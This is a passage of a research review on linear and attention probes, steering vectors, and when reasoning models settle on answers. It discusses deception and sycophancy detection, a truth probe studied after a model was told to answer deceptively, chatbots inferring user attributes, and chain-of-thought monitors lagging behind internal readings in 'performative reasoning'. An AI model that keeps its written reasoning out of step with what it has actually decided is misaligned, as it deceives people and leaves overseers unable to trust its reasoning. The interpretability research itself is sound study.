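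The contrast between detecting and steering is sharpest on AI Liar. All three directions detected deception there with an AUROC above 0.97, but none moved the model's judgment by even a tenth of the gap.

The differences between directions are hard to interpret exactly because of the problem with the coefficient described above. Only the mass-mean direction can move one class average all the way to the other, so the other two directions probably gave shorter steps at the same coefficient. On the Anthropic conversations, the attention direction with a coefficient of +2 had about the same effect as the mass-mean direction with +1.

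On Roleplaying, steering away from deception with a coefficient of −2 made the model more likely to call a transcript deceptive, the opposite of the expected effect. The NIE was 0.12 for mass-mean and 0.22 for logistic regression, higher than logistic regression reached at any positive coefficient. Some of the steering effect may therefore come from disturbing the model rather than from the meaning of the direction.

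A large NIE can also correspond to a modest change in probability. On the high-stakes examples that resembled the training data, mass-mean steering moved the NIE from −4.30 to 1.57, a change of 5.87. The underlying probability difference can only range from −1 to 1, so the unsteered model's answers barely distinguished high-stakes from low-stakes transcripts, with a gap of at most 2/5.87, or 0.34.

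The model's replies changed much less than its judgments. On the Anthropic conversations, mass-mean steering at +2 raised the average rating of the replies only from 1.67 to 2.38 and made them less coherent. On sycophancy, attention steering strongly changed the model's judgments, but the ratings of its replies stayed close to 1.

There were two exceptions. On high-stakes examples like those in the training data, mass-mean steering raised the rating from 4.08 to 7.54. On arithmetic, mass-mean steering at +1 raised the sycophancy rating from 1.04 to 9.42, but coherence fell from 8.17 to 4.17. The NIE was strongly negative at the same setting, meaning the model became less likely to call a transcript sycophantic even though its own replies looked sycophantic.

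Bajwa and Poesio suggest that the attention probe's direction worked best for steering sycophancy because mean pooling dilutes the one word that matters, as it did in detection. But they didn't try steering with a last-token direction, even though the last-token mass-mean probe was their best detector of sycophancy, so the result doesn't show that learned attention is necessary.

The experiment is also limited to one model with 8 billion parameters, and each rating averages only 24 replies. The researchers chose the layers by how well the mass-mean direction steered there, which favours that direction. They didn't check the ratings against human judgments, and they only tried to produce behaviours that were absent, not to suppress existing ones.

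### Changing a belief in past tokens

Steering is harder when the belief depends on a long chain of thought. A language model caches the results of its attention calculations for past tokens and reuses them for each new token. If the desert example's answer is stored at the question mark and in two sentences of the reasoning, adding *v* to the newest activation leaves all three cached copies unchanged.

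The effect on a later attention head depends on how much weight the head gives to steered tokens. Let *m* be their total weight and let *W* be the head's linear transformation. If the attention weights stay the same, adding *c*·*v* changes the head's output by

*m*·*c*·*Wv*

Steering every token gives *m* = 1. If the experimenter starts steering halfway through and the head gives new tokens only 5% of its weight, the change is 5% as large.

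The query of a real attention head, unlike the probe's, depends on the current activation, so steering can also change the model's attention weights. These changes may matter little in practice. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), a study of steering a model to refuse requests, found that the vectors acted mainly through the feed-forward blocks, the final output matrix and what attention heads copy. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found that a vector near the end of Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved the model's mathematics largely without relying on changes in attention.

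One way to deal with the cache is to run the existing text through the model again, adding the vector to past tokens as well. The model has to process all of a 2,000-token chain again, but it can do so in parallel. However, the written reasoning stays the same, and so do the cached results from layers below the steered one. If the text says that polar deserts don't count, the model could use that to answer "the Sahara" again.

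The other way is to steer from the start and throughout the answer, as Li and colleagues did. This can also change the reasoning, which makes it unclear whether the final answer changed because of the altered activations or because of the new text. The experimenter could test this by giving the new text to the unsteered model and forcing an answer. If the answer is the same as under steering, the text is enough to explain the change.

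Attention probes could help limit the edit to a few tokens. If *q*·*v* is zero, adding *c*·*v* to tokens with a total probe weight of *m* raises the probe's score by *m*·*c*‖*v*‖². But the weights show which tokens the probe reads the answer from, and the model may use different ones. Marks and Tegmark avoided this problem by using activation swaps to find the relevant tokens before steering.

### What success and failure show

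A successful intervention shows that the model's output depends on the direction when an experimenter changes it. This is stronger evidence than decoding alone that the model uses the direction, but it doesn't show that the direction represents what it is labeled as, as the "likely text" result demonstrates. It also doesn't show that the model uses the direction in ordinary runs, since a large push could take the activation outside its normal range. Random directions of the same length are a useful control for general disturbance, and swapping in values from real examples, as Emneby and colleagues did, keeps the activation's value along the direction within its normal range.

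Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, analyzed a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B after instructing the model to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to list the features that made up the probe's direction, then made a second list of the features to which the model's answer was most sensitive. The lists overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that appeared on both lists changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing the same number of features found only on the probe's list changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. On held-out statements, the effects of shared and probe-only features were much closer, at 12.2% and 8.5%.

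In one test by Tiwari and colleagues, steering changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only four the other way, and the model's accuracy didn't improve. They conclude that the shared features control the output without making it more truthful. A direction for the final answer could similarly make a model write the letter B without making it believe that B is correct. Reordering the options would help distinguish these cases, because a direction for the answer's content should make the model choose that answer's new letter. Steering with such a direction partway through the reasoning should also make the sentences that follow begin to support the new answer.

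A failed intervention has more possible explanations. The probe may have found the wrong direction even though a usable one exists, as in the birth-year experiment. The experimenter may also have chosen the wrong layer. In Bajwa and Poesio's experiment, steering high stakes and sycophancy worked best at layers 6 to 10, while detecting them worked best at layers 20 and 19, respectively. The step may have been too small, or the model may have recovered the original belief from tokens that the experimenter didn't change.

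Checking only the next token may also miss an effect. Palit and colleagues removed features in Gemma-2-2B that supported a toxicity probe but not the model's next token. The average toxicity score fell from 102.5 to 41.3, yet the next token never changed. This is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information. In their example of a harassment report containing a toxic quotation, the next word can be "removed" whether or not the model has registered the toxicity, which might affect only a later sentence.

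Steering along a direction may not improve a model's reasoning, even if the model uses that direction. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) steered attention heads along directions that separate correct from incorrect reasoning, and compared results on 256 problems with and without steering. Changing the number of heads, the choice of heads or the sign of the direction did not give a dependable improvement. When the experimenters steered all 22 available heads using probe directions, three outcomes improved and seven got worse. One possible reason is that such a direction indicates whether an attempt is going well but not what the next step should be.

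A failed steering test is more convincing if the experimenter also searches for a direction that works. Emneby and colleagues took the 100 components with the most weight in their unpenalised birth-year probe and trained a direction within them to change the model's answer. Even that direction had no effect, but those components contained only 34.8% of the probe's squared weight, so a direction in the remaining components might still work.

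## What each probe lets an experimenter test

The two kinds of probe suit different experiments. To edit a belief, an experimenter needs a direction for it and a place to apply the edit. Finding out when a model's answer settles requires readings throughout the text and may not involve any editing. Some questions take less work to answer without training a probe.

### Is the belief at this token, and does the model use it?

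Single-token probes suit this question if the experimenter knows which token to read. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) used these probes to show users what a chatbot, Meta's open model LLaMa2Chat-13B, had inferred about them. A panel beside the conversation displayed the chatbot's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Users could change an estimate and have the chatbot answer again.

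The researchers had no real conversations with labelled users, so they had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat play users with assigned attributes, which gave them 13,900 conversations. They trained the reading probes on the last token of an unfinished sentence they added to the conversation, such as "I think the age of this user is". They trained the control probes on the last token of the user's message, just before the chatbot's reply.

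The experimenters steered the chatbot by adding a probe's direction to the latest activation at ten layers for every token of the reply. They wrote 30 questions for each attribute and steered the chatbot towards two contrasting users, such as an adolescent and an older adult. They counted steering as successful if GPT-4 could tell which reply went with which user, which it would do about half the time by guessing.

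| Attribute | Reading probe, accuracy | Control probe, accuracy | Reading probe, steering success | Control probe, steering success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 96% | 90% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 91% | 80% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 93% | 87% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 95% | 93% | 97% |

The reading probes classified slightly better on every attribute, but the control probes steered better on every attribute, succeeding about 117 times out of 120, against 105 for the reading probes. Chen and colleagues suggest that the control probes benefited from training on the many different tasks users requested. The sentence added for the reading probes may also matter, because the model may infer the user's age to complete it, even if it would not have used age in its reply. A control probe reads a token that is present in ordinary use, so it better tests whether the belief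 is present when the model would use it.

Steering changed the content of the replies as well as their tone. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights. In a study with 19 participants, one man asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives and got an eight-day one after setting his status to low.

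The chatbot recommended dresses to the same participant, and the panel showed that the model had classified him as a woman. The probe had apparently read the model's mistaken classification correctly. After six turns of conversation, the panel matched what participants had reported about their age, gender and education 78% of the time. Averaged over all turns, it was right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). These figures combine the model's errors about the user with the probe's errors about the model, and only the chatbot's behaviour can help to separate them.

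In the steering tests, GPT-4 compared two steered replies with each other, so its success shows that the two directions have different, recognisable effects, but a real adolescent might still get a reply unlike the one steered towards adolescents. The researchers also assumed that the attributes were independent, although steering towards low status could easily change the model's estimate of education.

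Han and colleagues edited the activations at single tokens inside a chain of thought. In Qwen3.5-4B, on their synthetic task, they took the layer-20 activation from just before the model named one candidate and inserted it where the model was about to name another. The next name changed to match in 70.0% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the inserted activation came from a random position in the same text. The final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without an edit.

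The edited activation controlled which name the model wrote next but had almost no visible effect on its conclusion. Han and colleagues call the experiment exploratory and note that an activation just before a name has to contain whatever the model needs to write that name. The small effect on the final answer is also hard to interpret, because the model could still use the rest of the reasoning. Editing one token can show that a belief at that token matters, but it can rarely rule out such a belief elsewhere in the model.

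### When does the model settle on its answer?

Answering this question requires readings along the whole chain of thought. Boppana and colleagues compared the attention probe, forced answering and a chain-of-thought monitor (Gemini 2.5 Flash) as ways to get these readings for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. For forced answering, they ended the reasoning early, began the final reply in its required format and compared the model's probabilities for the four answer letters.

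On MMLU, the probe and forced answering often predicted the final answer at the start of the reasoning, while the monitor could do so only later. On one history question, the probe's confidence in option B was above 90% as soon as the prompt ended. DeepSeek-R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence did not change. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved together.

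The researchers call the MMLU pattern performative reasoning because the model keeps writing as if undecided when its activations already indicate a confident answer. They don't mean to imply that the model is deceptive. Training rewards correct final answers, so the text only has to help the model reach one and doesn't have to state it promptly.

They informally define performativity as the gap in accuracy between the monitor and the other methods. The number they report is slightly different. They fit a smooth curve to each method's accuracy, divide the chain into twentieths, and average the difference between the slopes:

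| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answering and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

If position in the chain runs from 0 to 1, the average difference in slope is the amount by which the gap closes between the start and the end. A value of 0.417 would mean that the gap between the probe and the monitor shrank by about 42 percentage points. A value near zero shows only that both improved at about the same rate. If the probe rose from 60% to 90% and the monitor from 30% to 60%, the measure would be zero, although the monitor was 30 points behind throughout. On GPQA-Diamond, the accuracy curves rule out such a persistent gap for DeepSeek-R1, because the two methods also started with similar accuracy.

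The contrast between the two sets of questions is much weaker in GPT-OSS, where the GPQA-Diamond value is about half the MMLU value. The size of the gap also depends on the fact that the monitor was told to abstain when in doubt, since a monitor told to answer more readily would probably have caught up sooner.

Forced answering strengthens the case that the model has an answer early on MMLU, because it doesn't rely on a trained probe that could have worked out the answer itself. But a model can give an answer on demand without having settled on it. Similarly, a person can have a good first guess and still benefit from checking it, if checking sometimes changes the guess.

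Model size also seems to matter. In the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy on MMLU was high almost from the start. In the distilled models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, it stayed fairly flat and rose late, and in the smallest, with 1.5 billion, it began near chance and climbed mostly in the second half. Early on, the gap between probe and monitor was smaller in the smaller models. Boppana and colleagues think the same questions are harder for small models, so they need more of their written reasoning. Size may not be the whole explanation, because the full model was also trained differently from the distilled ones, and the probes on the distilled models were less reliable.

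### Later tests of early commitment

Han and colleagues could not reproduce the early readings in the 7-billion-parameter distilled model. Their reader used only the latest 64 tokens. A quarter of the way through the reasoning, it predicted the final letter 29.4% of the time, compared with 26.7% for always choosing the most common letter. By the end it reached 91.5%. The short window could explain the early failure. If the model stores an early answer near the end of the question, that position falls outside the window once the reasoning is under way.

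Han and colleagues had more success in Qwen3-8B with a reader that covered the whole text. They tested it at points where the model was about to refer to an option other than its final answer. On the 242 questions with readings from both before and after the model first mentioned its final option, accuracy was 73.1% before that mention and 90.0% after it. On the 102 questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, the reader predicted the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time, so it was tracking the model's answer. These results, from a different model, support Boppana and colleagues' early readings, though Han and colleagues stress that they don't show when the model committed to the answer.

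In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked directly for the moment when a model commits to an answer. They forced an answer after every sentence and recorded *p*ᵢ, the model's confidence after sentence *i*. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest increase in confidence, *p*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ₋₁. For example, if the confidence starts at 0.20 and is 0.25, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.95 after the next four sentences, the boundary is the third of those sentences.

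The size of the largest increase is better evidence of a sudden decision than its existence, since every chain has one. In GPT-OSS 20B on MATH problems, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning in Gemma 4 26B and after 43% to 68% in GPT-OSS 20B, depending on the dataset. Scalena and colleagues conclude that model family matters more than task difficulty.

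That conclusion contradicts the MMLU results less directly than it seems to. Scalena and colleagues excluded every chain where the model could answer correctly without reasoning or where reasoning raised its confidence by less than 0.5. Boppana and colleagues found the most performative reasoning in such cases. The remaining questions were all hard enough for reasoning to help, so comparing them provides little evidence about how easy and hard questions differ.

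Scalena and colleagues also corrupted numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning on problems from the AIME mathematics competition. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary and cut off the rest of the text, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs. When they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary and left the earlier text intact, it stayed the same in 95%. With 50% of the numbers changed, these rates fell to 27% and 72%, respectively.

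The two conditions are unequal because the model saw the decisive reasoning uncorrupted only in the second. The test confirms that the text up to the boundary is enough to produce the answer. It is weaker evidence that the later text has no effect, since heavily corrupting it still changed 28% of the answers.

Studies differ on how common early commitment is. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared when an internal measure of the answer stabilises with when the answer appears in the text, across nine open models and seven benchmarks. The two matched on 61.9% of steps, and 58.0% of the mismatches came after the internal measure had stabilised. Agreement tended to be lower where reasoning improved accuracy most. This is some evidence against the view that reasoning is more genuine when the model needs it, although the internal measure may miss answers held across several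 tokens.

*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found almost no early commitment. When forced to answer after the first reasoning step, the model was correct in fewer than 5% of the cases it eventually answered correctly. This resembles the GPQA-Diamond pattern rather than the MMLU one.

A stricter definition of commitment would make these results easier to compare. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) counts a model as committed only once its direct answer is correct and stays correct at every later point tested. In the paper's arithmetic task, linear probes could read information about the carries, yet the direct answers usually became stable only near the end. An experimenter could apply the same rule with the model's final answer in place of the correct one. If the forced answers are B, B, C, B, B, B and the final answer is B, the model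 counts as committed from the fourth forced answer, even though the first already matches.

### Why an interrupted model may answer differently

Neither forced answering nor the probe is consistently more accurate. When they disagreed on MMLU, forced answering was more often right in DeepSeek-R1, at least early in the reasoning, while the probe was more often right in GPT-OSS. When they disagreed on GPQA-Diamond, forced answering was more often right in both models, perhaps because the probes were trained only on MMLU. In the distilled models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, the probe was more accurate throughout the reasoning. In the 14-billion and 32-billion models, the two methods were about equally accurate for the first half, but then forced answering became less accurate.

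It's surprising that more reasoning makes the forced answer a worse guide to the final one. One explanation is that the forced answer follows whatever the model was considering when the text stopped. If an experimenter cuts off the desert example just after a paragraph about how vast the Gobi is, the model may answer "the Gobi", even if its next paragraph would have rejected that option. *The Last Word Often Wins* provides some support for this explanation, because it found that a model given a finished chain of thought relies mainly on the answer stated in the text and doesn't retrace the reasoning.

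Models also rarely stop partway through their reasoning during training, and small ones may perform badly when forced to. Scalena and colleagues add that the wording of the request for an answer pushes the model to commit to one when it might have kept reasoning. A model might also recognise the interruption as a test and respond differently. A probe that reads an undisturbed run avoids this risk.

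A powerful probe may work out the answer itself, and forced answering has a similar problem. The interrupted model can use all its layers, over several tokens, to combine what it has written so far, so it may produce an answer it didn't have a moment earlier. A correct forced answer therefore shows that the model can reach the answer from the point of interruption with very little further computation.

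When the probe and the forced answer disagree, the experimenter can let the model continue normally from the same point many times. If nearly all the continuations end in the forced answer, the interruption probably had little effect on the answer. If they end in the probe's answer, the probe correctly predicted the model's final answer, and the forced answer reflects the interruption or a temporary preference.

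### Do written changes of mind match internal ones?

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "let me reconsider". Boppana and colleagues had the monitor label backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations as inflection points. They then separated the responses where the probe's confidence in the final answer stayed at 90% or more throughout from the rest. In DeepSeek-R1's MMLU responses, the high-confidence group had 0.020 inflections per step and the rest had 0.045. GPT-OSS had more in both groups, 0.053 and 0.096, but the ratio was similar.

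The paper's abstract overstates the result when it says that inflections occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. The high-confidence responses still had a rate of 0.020, or one inflection in every 50 steps, which is close to half the rate in the others. The difference per response is larger. DeepSeek-R1's overall rate of 0.038 implies that the high-confidence responses were a little over half as long as the others, so each would contain about a quarter as many inflections.

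This supports a link between written hesitation and uncertainty in the response as a whole. It doesn't show that a particular "wait" expresses a change in belief, because a hard question could make the probe less confident and the text more hesitant even if the two aren't connected at a given step.

The researchers checked whether inflections came within ten steps of a probe shift. They defined a shift as a change of at least 20 percentage points in the top option's probability between consecutive steps. In DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were about twice as likely after a shift as in stretches without one. For GPT-OSS on MMLU, the rates were 59% after a shift and 35% without one. On GPQA-Diamond, the pattern disappeared or reversed.

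The reverse test, from an inflection to a later shift, showed little or no effect in DeepSeek-R1 and some effect in GPT-OSS. The results also changed considerably with the window size and the threshold. The experiment therefore does not establish whether the written change or the internal one comes first.

An attention probe's reading can jump even when the latest token contains no new evidence, because a token that takes a large share of the softmax weight leaves less for the others. Let *D* be the probe's score for A minus its score for B, leaving out the constants, and let *d* be the same difference at the new token alone. As in the token-by-token update, the new token moves *D* towards *d* by a fraction of the gap equal to its share of the weight.

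Suppose there are only two options, A and B, and *D* is 4, so the probe gives A a probability of 98%. The next token has *d* = 0, meaning it favours neither option, but receives 75% of the weight. *D* falls to 1 and the probability of A falls to 73%. This would count as a probe shift, although the new token contains no evidence for B.

With one head, a neutral token can only move *D* towards zero, but with two it can also reverse the prediction. Suppose one head contributes −3, favouring B, and the other contributes +2, favouring A. If a neutral token takes 75% of the first head's weight and none of the second's, the total changes from −1 to 1.25. The probe then predicts A instead of B, based on evidence that may be hundreds of tokens old.

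The experimenter can check for this by looking at *d* as well as the total. A single-token linear probe offers a more independent check if it can read the answer at comparable positions, such as the ends of paragraphs. If its reading also moves towards the new answer at the same place, information about that answer is probably present there, though the model's attention may have carried it from earlier tokens. Single-token probes on DeepSeek-R1 were close to chance at most positions, so a flat reading from one would be weak evidence that the information is absent.

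Resampling tests whether the sentence affects the outcome. The experimenter restarts the model many times from just before the sentence and many times from just after it. If 30% of the continuations from before the sentence and 80% of those from after it end in A, the sentence made A more likely. With 50 continuations on each side, the difference has a standard error of up to ten percentage points, so only large effects would be clear.

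Testing one sentence with 100 continuations of 1,000 tokens each takes 100,000 tokens. Boppana and colleagues note that testing sentences throughout a long chain this way is often impractical for a model as large as DeepSeek-R1. An experimenter can use less compute by finding candidate sentences with the attention probe and resampling only around those and a few randomly chosen sentences for comparison.

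### Can the reasoning be stopped early?

If the probe's confidence is reliable, a system can stop the model as soon as the confidence passes a threshold. Boppana and colleagues took the probe's top option at that point as the answer and compared it with the correct answer. The DeepSeek-R1 probe stayed well calibrated when moved to GPQA-Diamond, but the GPT-OSS probe was well calibrated on MMLU and became overconfident on GPQA-Diamond.

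Good calibration on average doesn't guarantee good calibration at the stopping point. A noisy probe has many chances to cross the threshold during a long chain, and the system stops at the first crossing, which may be a brief upward fluctuation. Accuracy after stopping is therefore the more useful test. Boppana and colleagues' summary gives these results for a threshold of 95%, with accuracy as a share of what full reasoning achieves:

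| Questions | Tokens saved, DeepSeek-R1 | Tokens saved, GPT-OSS | Accuracy kept, DeepSeek-R1 | Accuracy kept, GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.7% | 61.3% | 96.7% | 94.9% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 33.4% | 26.1% | 100.8% | 98.2% |

The paper's abstract instead reports savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, and the body reports 80% and 40%, both at 97% of the original accuracy. The 40% saving on GPQA-Diamond uses a threshold of 80%, so the model stops sooner than in the table. The threshold can't explain the difference on MMLU, because the 80% saving and the table's 67.7% both use a 95% threshold and have almost the same accuracy.

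Different ways of averaging might explain the discrepancy. Suppose stopping early saves 90% of the tokens in each of four 500-token chains and 30% in one 4,000-token chain. The average saving per chain is 78%, but the saving in total tokens is 50%. Neither account of the results specifies how the savings were averaged, so about 68% is the safer figure to quote for MMLU.

The 100.8% on GPQA-Diamond amounts to about one extra correct answer on 157 test questions, so it isn't evidence that stopping early helps. The losses on MMLU matter more for the claim that the skipped reasoning was only a performance. DeepSeek-R1 lost about 3% of its accuracy there when the remaining reasoning was skipped. Either the probe misread the model's answer in those cases, or the model would have used the remaining reasoning to improve its answer.

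A probe with four fixed outputs can't supply the answer to an open question. Scalena and colleagues trained a probe to recognise whether the model has no clear answer, a temporary guess or its final answer. The probe attends only to the last tokens of recent sentences, which needs far less storage than reading every token. Once it detects a final answer, the system interrupts the model and asks it for that answer.

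In GPT-OSS 20B on MATH, stopping at the first such detection saved 39% of the tokens and kept 89% of the accuracy. Waiting for five detections in a row saved 26% and kept 98%. The probe also worked on other tasks, but not equally well. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, it saved only 6% of the tokens while accuracy fell from 97% to 86%. In Qwen3-14B, the probe detected a final answer too early in up to 21% of chains on unfamiliar tasks.

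A single-token probe may be enough when the model writes down intermediate answers. Zhang and colleagues trained one to judge whether such answers were right, and it reduced token use on MATH by 24% with almost no loss of accuracy. This kind of probe is simpler than an attention probe, but it works only after the model has stated an answer.

### A method for each question

The table gives the cheapest method that can reasonably answer each question, together with the mistake that its result most easily invites.

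| Question | Cheapest adequate method | Main false inference |
|---|---|---|
| What does the model take the user to be as it begins its reply? | Linear probe on the last token of the user's message | A reading that is wrong about the user must be wrong about the model |
| Does the model use that belief? | Steering along the probe's direction, compared with random directions | If steering has no effect, the model has no such belief |
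| Could the model answer before it starts reasoning? | Forced answering with no reasoning | The model has already settled on that answer |
| When does the final answer become predictable? | Forced answering for a few hundred chains, or an attention probe trained on prefixes for many more | The model commits to an answer as soon as it is predictable |
| Has the written reasoning revealed the answer? | Chain-of-thought monitor | If the monitor abstains, the model is undecided |
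| Does written hesitation go with internal uncertainty? | Attention probe's confidence over whole responses, compared among questions of similar difficulty | Each "wait" marks a change of belief |
| Did this sentence change the outcome? | Resampling from just before and just after it | A jump in the attention probe's reading shows that it did |
| Can the reasoning stop here? | Single-token correctness probe if the text states intermediate answers, otherwise an attention probe | The remaining reasoning would have had no effect |
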